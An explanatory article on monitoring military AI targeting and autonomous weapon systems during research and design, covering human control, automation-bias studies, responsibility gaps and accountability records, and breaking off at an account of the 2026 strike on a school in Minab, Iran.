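# Monitoring military AI during research and design to keep humans in control and accountable

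## What is monitoring before deployment, and who would do it?

Pre-deployment monitoring is the systematic oversight of a military AI system during its research, design, development and testing, before armed forces use it in operations. A parliament, a national auditor, a research funding agency, a review board inside a defence ministry or another state can do it. Monitoring starts this early because, by the time a soldier switches the system on, other people have already decided what it can recognise, how confident it has to be before it flags a target, what appears on the screen and whether anyone can call off an attack once it has begun.

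Such oversight has two main aims, human control and accountability. Human control is a person's ability to understand, direct, limit and stop a system's use of force in the circumstances at hand. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person, organisation or state to explain a decision and bear the consequences. Public debate about both mostly concerns the moment of use, but Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, think this is the wrong place to begin. An autonomous system is most autonomous when in use, whereas people do everything by hand at the start of its life. Starting with who is to blame when the system strikes civilians leaves out most of the people whose choices led to the strike. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) make a similar point about aircraft, which cannot fly without designers, manufacturers, regulators,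 maintainers and pilots, and they count all of these people as part of the system.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some air-defence systems already do this when their crews set them to automatic mode. They detect an incoming object and fire at it, within limits that people programmed beforehand. Conn and Bode cite a count of at least 89 militaries with air-defence systems, and note that failures have brought down civilian airliners and hit friendly forces. Much of this technology is older automation, and software that has learned its behaviour from examples is even harder to predict.

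A decision-support system analyses information or proposes targets or actions, while a person formally decides. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It takes in satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, draws a yellow box around each potential target and proposes a weapon for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Palantir maintains that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report published by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

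The word "formally" in that definition matters because a person with little time and no source of information besides the system's recommendation may decide in name only. In March 2026 the director of the US intelligence agency that had overseen Maven said it produced up to 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If twenty people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. An overseer would therefore ask much the same questions about both kinds of system. The international debate dealt mainly with autonomous weapons at first, as the policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* recounts, but it now also covers AI that helps people choose targets.

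### One project, from stated need to update

A system's life cycle runs from the first statement of need to retirement, and specialists divide it in different ways. *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024), by the engineers' association IEEE with contributions from Conn and Bode, has nine stages. It adds five activities that continue throughout, including assessing risk and passing responsibility and knowledge from one group to the next. Eight steps are enough here to follow a single project.

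Suppose an army wants software that finds enemy vehicles in camera images and radar returns and recommends targets to an operator. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced a hypothetical programme of this kind, Targeting AI, through the Pentagon's rules for buying software to see what documents the team would have to produce. The American documents described below come from their example, and other states have their own.

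The project begins with a statement of need, in which officers write that analysts cannot keep up with the incoming images and describe what the software should do about it. An overseer can read this requirement, the first budget request and any risk assessment that came with them. CNA, a US defence research organisation, drew up a checklist of risks for the Pentagon to work through before it develops or deploys an autonomous system, and an overseer could usefully ask for a completed copy at this point. US rules also require the team to write strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and later support before full development starts. An official called the Decision Authority accepts the risk and approves the move to the next phase, so there is a signed approval on file from the start.

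Research comes next, to find out whether the system can work. It produces grant applications, progress reports to the funder, prototype code, published papers and bills for computing power, and little of this has to look military.

The team then collects its data, many thousands of images in which people have marked the vehicles by hand. An inspector can examine the images, the instructions given to the people who labelled them, and the records of where each batch came from. This may be the most informative stage for an outsider without much technical training, since anybody can notice that a collection has no pictures taken in snow, or hardly any civilian lorries. But the records may not exist. Lugo and Davis graded US guidance on data as only "partial" for their imagined programme. The rules they examined cover protecting data and securing the rights to it, but set no specific requirements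 for where the data comes from or how good the labels are.

During design, engineers choose the type of model, the confidence level at which it reports a vehicle, and the screen that shows the operator the result. They produce specifications, mock-ups of the display and minutes of design reviews. The minutes are especially useful because they can show which alternatives the team rejected and who rejected them.

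Training is the step in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. The artefacts are the weights, the training settings and the logs. An overseer cannot tell from the weights what the model will do. What Lugo and Davis call an AI bill of materials is more useful. It is an inventory of the datasets, the training settings and any ready-made model the team built on. They want programmes to keep one because a ready-made model can bring hidden or deliberately planted flaws into the finished system.

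Testers then run the model on unseen images and in field trials. Their plan, raw results and list of failures are more informative than a pass mark. Conn and Bode point out that there are no common standards for testing such systems in defence, so two programmes with the same result may have been tested quite differently.

When the army fields the software, it issues manuals, trains operators and authorises use. Pre-deployment monitoring in the strict sense ends here, but commanders still depend on documents from the earlier stages to judge whether the software is reliable enough for an operation. Monitoring resumes when the team updates the software. For example, if the enemy repaints its vehicles and the model's accuracy falls, the team collects new images and retrains the model. Version histories, incident reports and new test results show whether the fielded software is still the software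 that the testers approved. US guidance is weak at this stage too, according to Lugo and Davis, who found little on what should trigger retraining or how to manage a decline in performance.

### A state's own projects, and other states' projects

How much a monitor can see depends on who it is. A state that monitors its own projects can demand nearly every item in the list above. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, recommends a steering committee in the ministry to oversee all AI programmes, ethics boards for high-risk projects, detailed logs of decisions, and reviews during development and before deployment. Parliaments and auditors monitor projects through their oversight of spending, and research funders do so through grant conditions.

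However, a legislator who follows the budget will see a project most clearly after it has left the stages that pre-deployment monitoring is supposed to cover. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a protected line in the long-term defence budget. According to Tom's Hardware, this brings visibility across budget cycles that experimental programmes lack.

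Domestic monitoring mainly serves control and accountability, because the overseer has authority over the people who build the system. A ministry can order a different display, a parliament can withhold funds, and either can require a named official to sign for each decision. These signatures are relevant to what lawyers and philosophers call the responsibility gap, where a system causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible.

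One state watching another has no such authority and sees far less. It has scientific papers, purchasing notices, recruitment, satellite pictures, the work of its intelligence services and whatever the other side chooses to tell it. It cannot improve its rival's operator screen and would have no reason to. It can gain time to prepare for a new capability, and grounds for restraint. Persi Paoli and colleagues worry that fear of falling behind will push states to adopt AI early and test it badly. A government with good evidence that its rival is not close to fielding a system can take the time to finish its own trials. Such evidence would also matter to preventive arms control, in which states agree on limits before a weapon is ready.

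Records that a state keeps for its own auditors could in principle also reassure a foreign government. Few defence ministries will want to hand them over, since an enemy could use a list of a model's failures to work out how to defeat it.

### What monitoring is not

Monitoring covers both testing and legal review. In the target-recognition project, testing and evaluation measures whether the software performs as required under stated conditions, for instance how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. Legal review determines whether it would be lawful to use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to make this determination. Legal review depends on sound tests, but good test results do not by themselves show that using the weapon would be lawful. The overseer reads the test report and the lawyer's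 opinion, and finds out whether anybody changed the software in response.

Verification means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement, using evidence beyond the state's own word, so it requires an agreement. Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a December 2025 paper by a Harvard study group, found no global agreement that regulates military AI, only overlapping, non-binding frameworks. Confidence-building measures are less demanding steps, voluntary or agreed, that reduce mistrust without limiting weapons. Persi Paoli and colleagues list four for military AI: exchanges of information, advance notice of certain exercises or deployments, joint groups of technical experts, and a channel for reporting incidents and near-misses. The notices and incident reports mostly concern systems that already work, but information exchanges and expert groups could also cover development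 if the participants wanted them to.

### Why act early, and the obvious doubt

A system is easier to change early in development. If a reviewer notices during data collection that the images contain hardly any civilian lorries, the team can take more pictures. If no one notices until the system is fielded, the team must also label the new pictures, retrain and retest the system, and send a new version to every unit. Operators must then unlearn their trust in the old version.

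Fewer people also have a stake in the project at that point. Maven began in 2017 as a programme to label drone imagery, with Google as the technology partner, and in 2018 protests by Google's employees led the company to leave. By May 2025 Palantir's contract had a ceiling of $1.3 billion. In September 2026 a Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use the system, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Anyone who wanted a fundamental change now would have to persuade the users, the supplier and the people who manage its permanent budget line. Early objections have limits too, since the protest changed the contractor but did not stop the project.

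The Belfer Center paper goes furthest in arguing for early action. It proposes "preventive security governance", in which states write down norms before harm occurs, and developers build legal obligations into a system's design and halt development if they cannot make the system comply. The British defence ministry took nearly the opposite position in *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022). It declined to filter out ideas "when they are still on the drawing board", arguing that early self-imposed limits risk being arbitrary and soon out of date. This is a fair objection to a rule that stops projects early, but a much weaker one to monitoring, because an overseer can follow an idea from the start and forbid nothing until there is something definite to judge.

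A harder problem is that early research has many possible uses. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven with a memorandum that made its military purpose clear. That June, researchers at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", a paper about machine translation that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's general-purpose language models. Nothing in the paper pointed to weapons. Yet according to the Belfer Center paper, the transformer opened up a range of new military applications, and leading AI companies that at first banned military use of their models have since dropped the ban. Researchers at a Chinese university have used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Maven itself uses Claude, a general-purpose model from the US company Anthropic, according to the Reuters report.

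For a component like that, the life cycle runs in a different order, because a company did the research, data collection and initial training before the military stated its need. The doubt is therefore a strong objection to monitoring basic research for military intent, but only a weak objection to monitoring that starts once somebody has put a military purpose in writing. The Belfer Center paper would require a ministry that buys a finished model to seek information from the developer and test the model for legal compliance. How much the ministry learns will depend on what the company recorded and is willing to share.

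## How do design choices decide how much control a human has?

Human control comes in degrees. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (Boardman and McNeish) lists six things that a NATO research team thinks a person needs for control: a free choice between courses of action, a way to change what the system does, time to decide, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. A person can have some of these and lack others. For example, an operator with an abort button but only two seconds to press it has a way to change what the system does but too little time to decide.

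People can also exercise control at different moments. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise while it is happening. A planner who sets limits a week ahead has time to think but can only guess who will be in the street, while the operator on the day can see the street but may have no time to think. Many design choices move a decision from the operator to the planner or the engineer.

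### From the task to the abort button

The task given to the army's vehicle-recognition software affects how much its operator has to decide. If the software only marks vehicles in an image, the operator must still judge whether a vehicle is military and worth attacking. If it ranks targets and recommends a weapon, the operator only has to accept or reject the recommendation. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) worries that such software determines which options reach a commander at all. The commander can refuse a building the software highlights, but is unlikely to consider one it left out. The task can also grow after approval. According to Assaad and Dorsey (2025) in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Maven's operators came to use it for targeting by experimenting with it.

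Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that training data is a form of prior control. The people who select and label the images determine what the system classifies as a "military vehicle," and they have months to do it. But they cannot foresee all the effects. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* warns that biased or incomplete data can distort a system's decisions in unpredictable ways.

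A vague target category leaves more for the machine to interpret. van Diggelen and colleagues compare three naval weapons. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. An intelligent mine explodes when it recognises the sound of a type of ship that people chose, so the mine selects the particular ship. An unmanned boat with orders to neutralise any contact that it classifies as a threat has even more freedom, because it also determines what counts as a threat. The researchers do not think anyone can draw a sharp line between carrying out a decision and making one. But an engineer who replaces "threat" with a short list of vehicle types has clearly moved the system towards human control.

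The screen's design affects how well the operator understands the situation and the system. If the screen shows only a box around a lorry with "87%" next to it, the operator has little basis for questioning the label. Adding the original image, the time it was taken and the features that led to the label gives the operator something to check.

An operator's control over a weapon depends on both the time allowed to intervene and what the weapon does by default. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes two hypothetical weapons that choose their own targets. Nobody can override Weapon A, while an operator can veto Weapon B's attack, but only within a very short time. If that time is too short to understand what is happening, Weapon B is in practice no different from Weapon A, even though a human nominally supervises it. The default matters when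 the operator doesn't respond. If Weapon B fires unless somebody objects, an operator who is busy, confused or cut off by jamming has in effect approved the attack. If it holds fire unless somebody approves, the same lack of response means a missed target. Holding fire is usually the safer default for civilians, but it could get a ship's crew killed when a missile is seconds away.

Limits on where and how long a weapon can operate constrain it even when nobody is supervising it. Navies use the autonomous firing mode of Goalkeeper, a naval gun made by Thales, against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. A commander who confines a system to one valley for twenty minutes has a fair idea of who is there, but if it may roam a province for a week, that knowledge will be out of date long before the system attacks. Boardman and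 McNeish note that such limits may be the only control left if the enemy jams the radio link or there are more machines than people can supervise.

An operator's ability to abort depends on nearly everything above. The link must work, the weapon must still be able to stop, and the screen must show the operator a reason to abort.

### A threshold, one operator and an eight-hour shift

Engineers also set a confidence threshold, the score above which the software reports an object as a target. The numbers in the following example are invented.

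Suppose the software examines 10,000 objects during an eight-hour shift and 100 of them are military. With a permissive threshold, it finds 95% of the military objects and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, so the operator receives 95 true alerts and 495 false ones. With a strict threshold, it finds 80% and wrongly flags 0.5%, so the operator receives 80 true alerts and about 50 false ones. An operator who never takes a break therefore has an average of about 49 seconds per alert with the permissive threshold and about 220 seconds with the strict one.

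| | Permissive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 95 | 80 |
| False alerts | 495 | about 50 |
| Military objects missed | 5 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 16% | about 62% |
| Time per alert | about 49 seconds | about 222 seconds |

With an error rate of 5%, roughly five out of six alerts are wrong because there are so many harmless objects. If the operator catches nine in ten false alerts, about 50 civilian objects still end up on the target list with the permissive threshold, and about 5 with the strict one. The real difference would probably be larger, because mistakes are harder to catch in 49 seconds than in nearly four minutes.

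The strict threshold misses 15 more targets. The army can look again tomorrow for lorries in a depot, but missing a rocket launcher aimed at a town may be unacceptable. Choosing the threshold is a judgement about military need and civilian risk, so it is worth finding out whether a commander made it or an engineer picked the number because it scored well. The army could also keep the permissive threshold and put five operators on the shift, which would give each alert about 244 seconds.

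A threshold that works in one place may not work in another. Suppose the army moves the permissive version to a front where 1,000 of the 10,000 objects are military. It now produces 950 true alerts and 450 false ones. Most of these 1,400 alerts are correct, but a single operator has about 21 seconds for each.

Lavender, a system that the Israeli military has used to identify suspected militants in Gaza, may be an example of this choice. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, relaying an investigation by +972 Magazine, reported that Lavender selected over 30,000 targets and that personnel ignored a 10% false positive rate. If that rate means a tenth of the targets were misidentified, more than 3,000 people were wrongly listed. Early reports also suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in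 *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that this was probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If so, the most important decision was which confidence level to accept, and somebody made it once for thousands of cases.

### Do people follow the machine?

Extra time helps only if the operator uses it to think. Much of the legal and ethical writing on targeting software assumes that operators will not, because of automation bias, which is excessive trust in a machine's advice. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when it is right. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not believe it.

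Kahn and colleagues tested for both mistakes in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, similar in age and education, who had taken the same test in 2022. Each participant judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

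In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These percentages are out of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and experience with AI, they estimated rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

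Both groups apparently rejected correct advice much more often, in 44% and 45% of trials, but I would not rely much on these figures.

The researchers counted advice as rejected whenever a participant kept their original answer. Judging by the number of trials, this probably includes people who already agreed with the machine. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

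Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made hardly any difference. A screen that exaggerates how well the software did in testing would therefore mislead even people who pay attention to test results.

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from intelligence officers, especially if the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. More detailed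 information closed the gap. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), adds that explanations led participants to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully.

The team found no evidence of automation bias. But comparing software with intelligence officers mainly measures which of them people trust more, and someone could trust the software less than an officer and still trust it too much.

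In Australia, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) asked participants whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without AI labels on the screen. The labels had no significant effect in simple scenes, where people were confident in what they saw for themselves. Civilian research is more mixed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and many of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the answer.

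So operators will not necessarily approve whatever the machine recommends, but these experiments were very different from a shift with 590 alerts. The West Point test took a median of 12 minutes, so it is weak evidence about anyone's five-hundredth decision of the day. It also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. The 20 military objects that the strict threshold misses would cause such errors, and so would a school that the software never marked. The strict threshold may also make operators less careful with the false alerts that remain, because most of the alerts they see are correct. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate.

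### Proposals for designing control in

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose team design patterns, which are reusable ways of dividing a task between people and machines. Their example is a surveillance drone that may have to fly low over civilians. In one pattern, the drone flies by itself while a person watches and takes over when civilians appear. In another, a person forbids low flight over civilians before the mission and the drone obeys the rule. A third combines rules set in advance with a human decision at the last moment. In another version, the machine recognises a morally sensitive situation and hands it to a person. That would spare the person constant watching, but it only works if the machine can recognise such situations.

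The researchers also put eight soldiers into a virtual-reality mission with robot dogs. The soldiers cared about control, but several did not want to have to approve many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Eight people are far too few for firm conclusions, but their complaints suggest that adding approval requests can be a poor way to add control, and that a few good rules set beforehand might work better.

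The NATO group turned its six dimensions into draft requirements for engineers. One of them states that a system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project team must replace the bracketed words with its own figure and devise a test with real users. If the army in the invented example required 120 seconds per alert at the busiest expected time, the permissive threshold with one operator would fail and the strict threshold would pass. An overseer can check the system against a definite figure, but the project team must still decide how much time is sufficient, which is the hardest question.

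Firlej and Taeihagh use the broader term "control-by-design" for the steps that make a weapon reliable and predictable before use, such as testing and legal review. They contrast it with a "finger on the button" that can stop the weapon during an attack. They draw on the 2012 version of US Directive 3000.09, which they criticise for requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying the level. Assaad and Dorsey want engineers to include explainability and auditability in the requirements from the start, and think models whose reasoning nobody can examine are ill-suited to military decisions.

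### Can control be designed in?

Critics of these proposals have a strong point that human control is hard to measure. States have not agreed on a definition of human control over autonomous weapons. Boardman and McNeish list competing terms that combine "meaningful", "appropriate" or "sufficient" with "control", "judgment" or "involvement". Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest measuring whether people feel in control, whether they have enough expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they later consider the team's decisions ethical. Feeling in control is a poor measure by itself, since a confident operator may have no influence at all. Later approval is not much better, because people tend to defend what they have done. Time and awareness are more promising, because testers can measure how many seconds an operator has and can stop a simulation to ask what is on the road. Somebody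 still has to decide what result is good enough.

The other criticism is that control depends on training, orders and tempo, which engineers do not determine. The West Point experiment supports this, since cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians doing the same task. Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation is at fault if it tells staff, through its standard procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Assaad and Dorsey, who favour building legal requirements into design, concede that Lavender and another Israeli targeting system, Gospel, could in principle pass a formal legal review. They think the problem lies less in the systems' design than in how the military uses them.

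Speed is perhaps the most serious problem. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces fifty a day. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not attack everything, a limit that software removes. A better display might help the operator reject mistaken targets, but it would not restrain a commander who wants to strike all fifty.

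Van Diggelen and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that their patterns support control but do not guarantee it. Design still sets an upper limit on control, although it cannot ensure that anyone reaches that limit. Even a well-trained operator cannot see information that the screen does not show or recall a weapon that has no receiver. If the system allows less time for a veto than a person needs to understand the situation, the operator cannot make an informed decision but can still be blamed for the outcome.

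I think this reply is right, with one qualification.

Users can sometimes change the limit. In the invented example, a commander with the permissive threshold can add operators to allow more time for each decision, and a commander with the strict threshold can cancel out the extra time by ordering approvals within ten seconds. If the software lets users change the threshold in the field, a unit under pressure to find more targets can cut the time for each decision from 222 seconds back to 49. Engineers therefore have to decide who may change the setting, how far, and whether the software records each change.

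## Can early oversight make someone answerable for harm?

If targeting software logs every change to its threshold, an investigator can find out who lowered it before a strike that went wrong. But some philosophers think that if a machine is independent enough, nobody could fairly be blamed for the harm, even with a perfect log.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in "The responsibility gap" (2004). He assumes that people are answerable for a machine only if they control it, meaning they know enough to predict what it will do and are free to choose otherwise. With an ordinary machine, either the manufacturer or the operator has that control. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither can predict its behaviour, and nobody has enough control to answer for some of its actions. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such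 machines or accept the gap.

Robert Sparrow made the argument about weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have already surrendered, and does so by its own choice and not through a malfunction. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can fight a war justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The candidates here are the programmers, the commander and the machine.
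3. The programmers cannot fairly answer, because an autonomous weapon makes choices they could not predict, and they told the buyer so.
4. The commander cannot, because the order to launch did not determine whom the weapon would attack.
5. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
6. So nobody can fairly answer for these deaths, and it is wrong to send such a weapon to war.

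Both arguments concern machines that are more independent than most military software. The army's vehicle-recognition software, for example, does not learn between updates, so investigators can run the same version on the same image and see whether it makes the same mistake. A weaker form of the worry remains, because nobody can list in advance every image that such a model will get wrong. But a drug company cannot predict which patients will react badly to a pill either, and people still expect it to measure how often that happens and print a warning.

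### Who could answer?

Most replies to Sparrow reject his claim about the commander. An officer who launches a weapon that sometimes misidentifies its targets risks other people's lives, and can be held responsible for taking that risk even without having chosen the victim. Sparrow had considered this objection and accepted that armies already hold officers responsible for stray artillery shells, but he thought the comparison became less fair the more the weapon chose for itself. Marcus Schulzke replied in "Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility" (2013) that a military hierarchy already divides responsibility between levels and limits what each level may do. He argued that if autonomous weapons operate inside that hierarchy, their creators and their civilian and military superiors can share responsibility.

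How accountable a commander is depends on what the commander knew. If the manual listed the software as working in all weather, an officer who used it in snow did not knowingly take a risk, and the obvious person to question is whoever approved the manual. Sparrow's argument is consistent with this, since he excuses programmers only if they disclosed the weapon's limits and worked carefully. That excuse does not cover an engineer who saw the failures in testing and left them out of the report, or an official who read about the failures and signed anyway.

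### What a state owes

A state's responsibility is separate from any individual's guilt. International law treats the acts of a state's armed forces as acts of the state, a rule already in the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare. If an act was unlawful, the state must stop and make reparation, whether or not a soldier has been convicted and even if a private company wrote the software. What people knew can still matter, because the lawfulness of an attack may depend on which precautions were feasible.

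The rule is hard to enforce. No court decided who was at fault after the warship Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. Relatives of the victims sued the US government and companies that had built the ship's combat system, but an American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, ruling that US law bars claims arising from combat. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal responsibility.

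Rebecca Crootof's "War Torts" (2016) proposes that states pay compensation for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons, even if no individual acted wilfully. That would give defence ministries a financial reason to test carefully, but it would not show which official had accepted a bad test result.

### Why developers are hard to prosecute

Developers of an autonomous weapon decide in advance some of what a soldier used to decide during the attack. In "Mind the Gap" (2014), Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack consider whether these developers can commit war crimes. In principle they can, but a prosecutor would face several difficulties.

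One obstacle is intent. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it is a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. The accused must generally mean to cause the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. An engineer who has measured a 5% false-alert rate knows that the software will flag some civilian lorries, but expects an operator to reject those alerts. Marta Bo examined this mental element in a 2021 article on autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap. Criminal liability depends largely on whether knowingly risking civilians' lives is enough, and military investigators have often assumed that it is not. When an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the Pentagon disciplined 16 of its personnel but denied that there had been a war crime, on the grounds that nobody had meant to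 hit a hospital.

Causation is also difficult to prove, since testers, an approving official, a commander and an operator all stand between the engineer and the death. Bo argues in a later chapter, "Are Programmers In or Out of Control?", that this chain does not automatically excuse programmers. In her view, their control begins at the start of development and extends into use, as far as the risks were foreseeable. If she is right, whether a court can convict a programmer may depend on what the project's files record about foreseeable risks.

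A war crime must also have a link to an armed conflict, but the engineer may have finished work in peacetime, years before the war. A prosecutor could treat the engineer as an accessory to the later attack only if that attack was a crime, and it may not have been one if the operator honestly believed the software's output. The Court's statute also requires an accessory to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, which hardly any engineer does.

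Finally, many people share the work. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) discuss software that advises leaders on whether to go to war, and draw attention to the integrators who fit such software into an existing organisation. People usually blame failures on "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators, whose job was to make sure developers understood how the software would be used and users understood what it displayed.

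There is precedent for convicting suppliers. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, and his deputy, because they knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. It acquitted the firm's technician, who had no influence over the supply. Prosecutors could prove that kind of knowledge and influence only in an extreme case. Ordinary domestic law is more promising for most failures because it punishes some kinds of negligence. A contractor who hides failed tests from the buyer may also have committed fraud.

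### What early records add

In Khachatryan's *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, an international lawyer proposes that armed forces link every stage, from data collection to post-attack review, to identifiable people or teams with the power to act. Legal, technical and operational authorities would sign recurring reviews, and tamper-resistant records would let investigators trace a decision years later.

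Suppose the army's software marks a school bus in snow as a military vehicle, an operator approves the strike, and children die. The developer says nobody could have foreseen the error. The table shows how whether someone can be held answerable depends on what investigators find in the project's files.

| What the files contain | What follows | Who has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| A test report showing frequent errors in snow, which the developer never sent to the ministry | The developer knew | The people who withheld the report |
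| The same report, and a signed approval for use in all weather | The ministry knew and accepted the risk | The official who signed |
| An approval that forbids use in snow | The ministry knew and set a limit | The commander, if the limit reached the unit |
| Minutes in which an engineer asks for snow tests and a manager refuses | Someone foresaw the problem and nobody looked | The manager |
| Good results from careful snow tests | The fault may have been unforeseeable | Perhaps no individual, though the state may still owe reparation |

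With these documents, an investigator can ask about a particular person and date instead of relying on a general claim about unpredictable machines. None of the documents proves a crime, and they can also clear people, as the last case shows.

The files are most useful if they include what the team assumed and did not test. Otherwise, a developer who avoids awkward tests has less to explain afterwards than one who runs them and records the failures. An overseer can remove that advantage by requiring a signed list of untested conditions, such as snow, before approval, so that somebody has accepted the risk of each one.

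### Paperwork, secrecy and the moral crumple zone

A signed approval can protect the people it was meant to hold accountable. In 1988 the US Supreme Court decided the case of David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father claimed that he drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. More thorough oversight may therefore give the contractor a better defence. The warning requirement reduces this problem, since a contractor who wants the protection has to disclose what it knows, and the official who received the warning then has to explain how they responded.

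Investigations can protect institutions too. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. The Army's heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages concludes that "[e]very effort was made" to prevent their deaths, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. Witnesses told CBS that the buildings were not fortified against drones, and that before the war they had seen intelligence placing the site on an Iranian target list. The case did not involve targeting software, but it shows that even a long report settles little when the institution under investigation writes and redacts it. Design records therefore need at least one reader outside the project with a security clearance and the authority to see the originals.

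Records can also lead investigators to the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but here the operator takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A light on the control panel indicated that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. The presidential commission also found that an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned colleagues after a similar incident elsewhere, but the warning never reached the plant.

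An operator who has an average of 49 seconds for each alert could easily end up in the same position. The log would show the operator's name next to every approval, but not who decided that one person was enough for the shift. A list of responsible people can also put a junior engineer in this position if they signed for a dataset without the money or time to improve it. Khachatryan's condition that the named people must have the power to act is therefore essential. The record should include, beside each signature, what the signatory could have changed or stopped, and who set the deadline and the staffing.

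### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead, while Amnesty International counted 156 people killed, 120 of them children.

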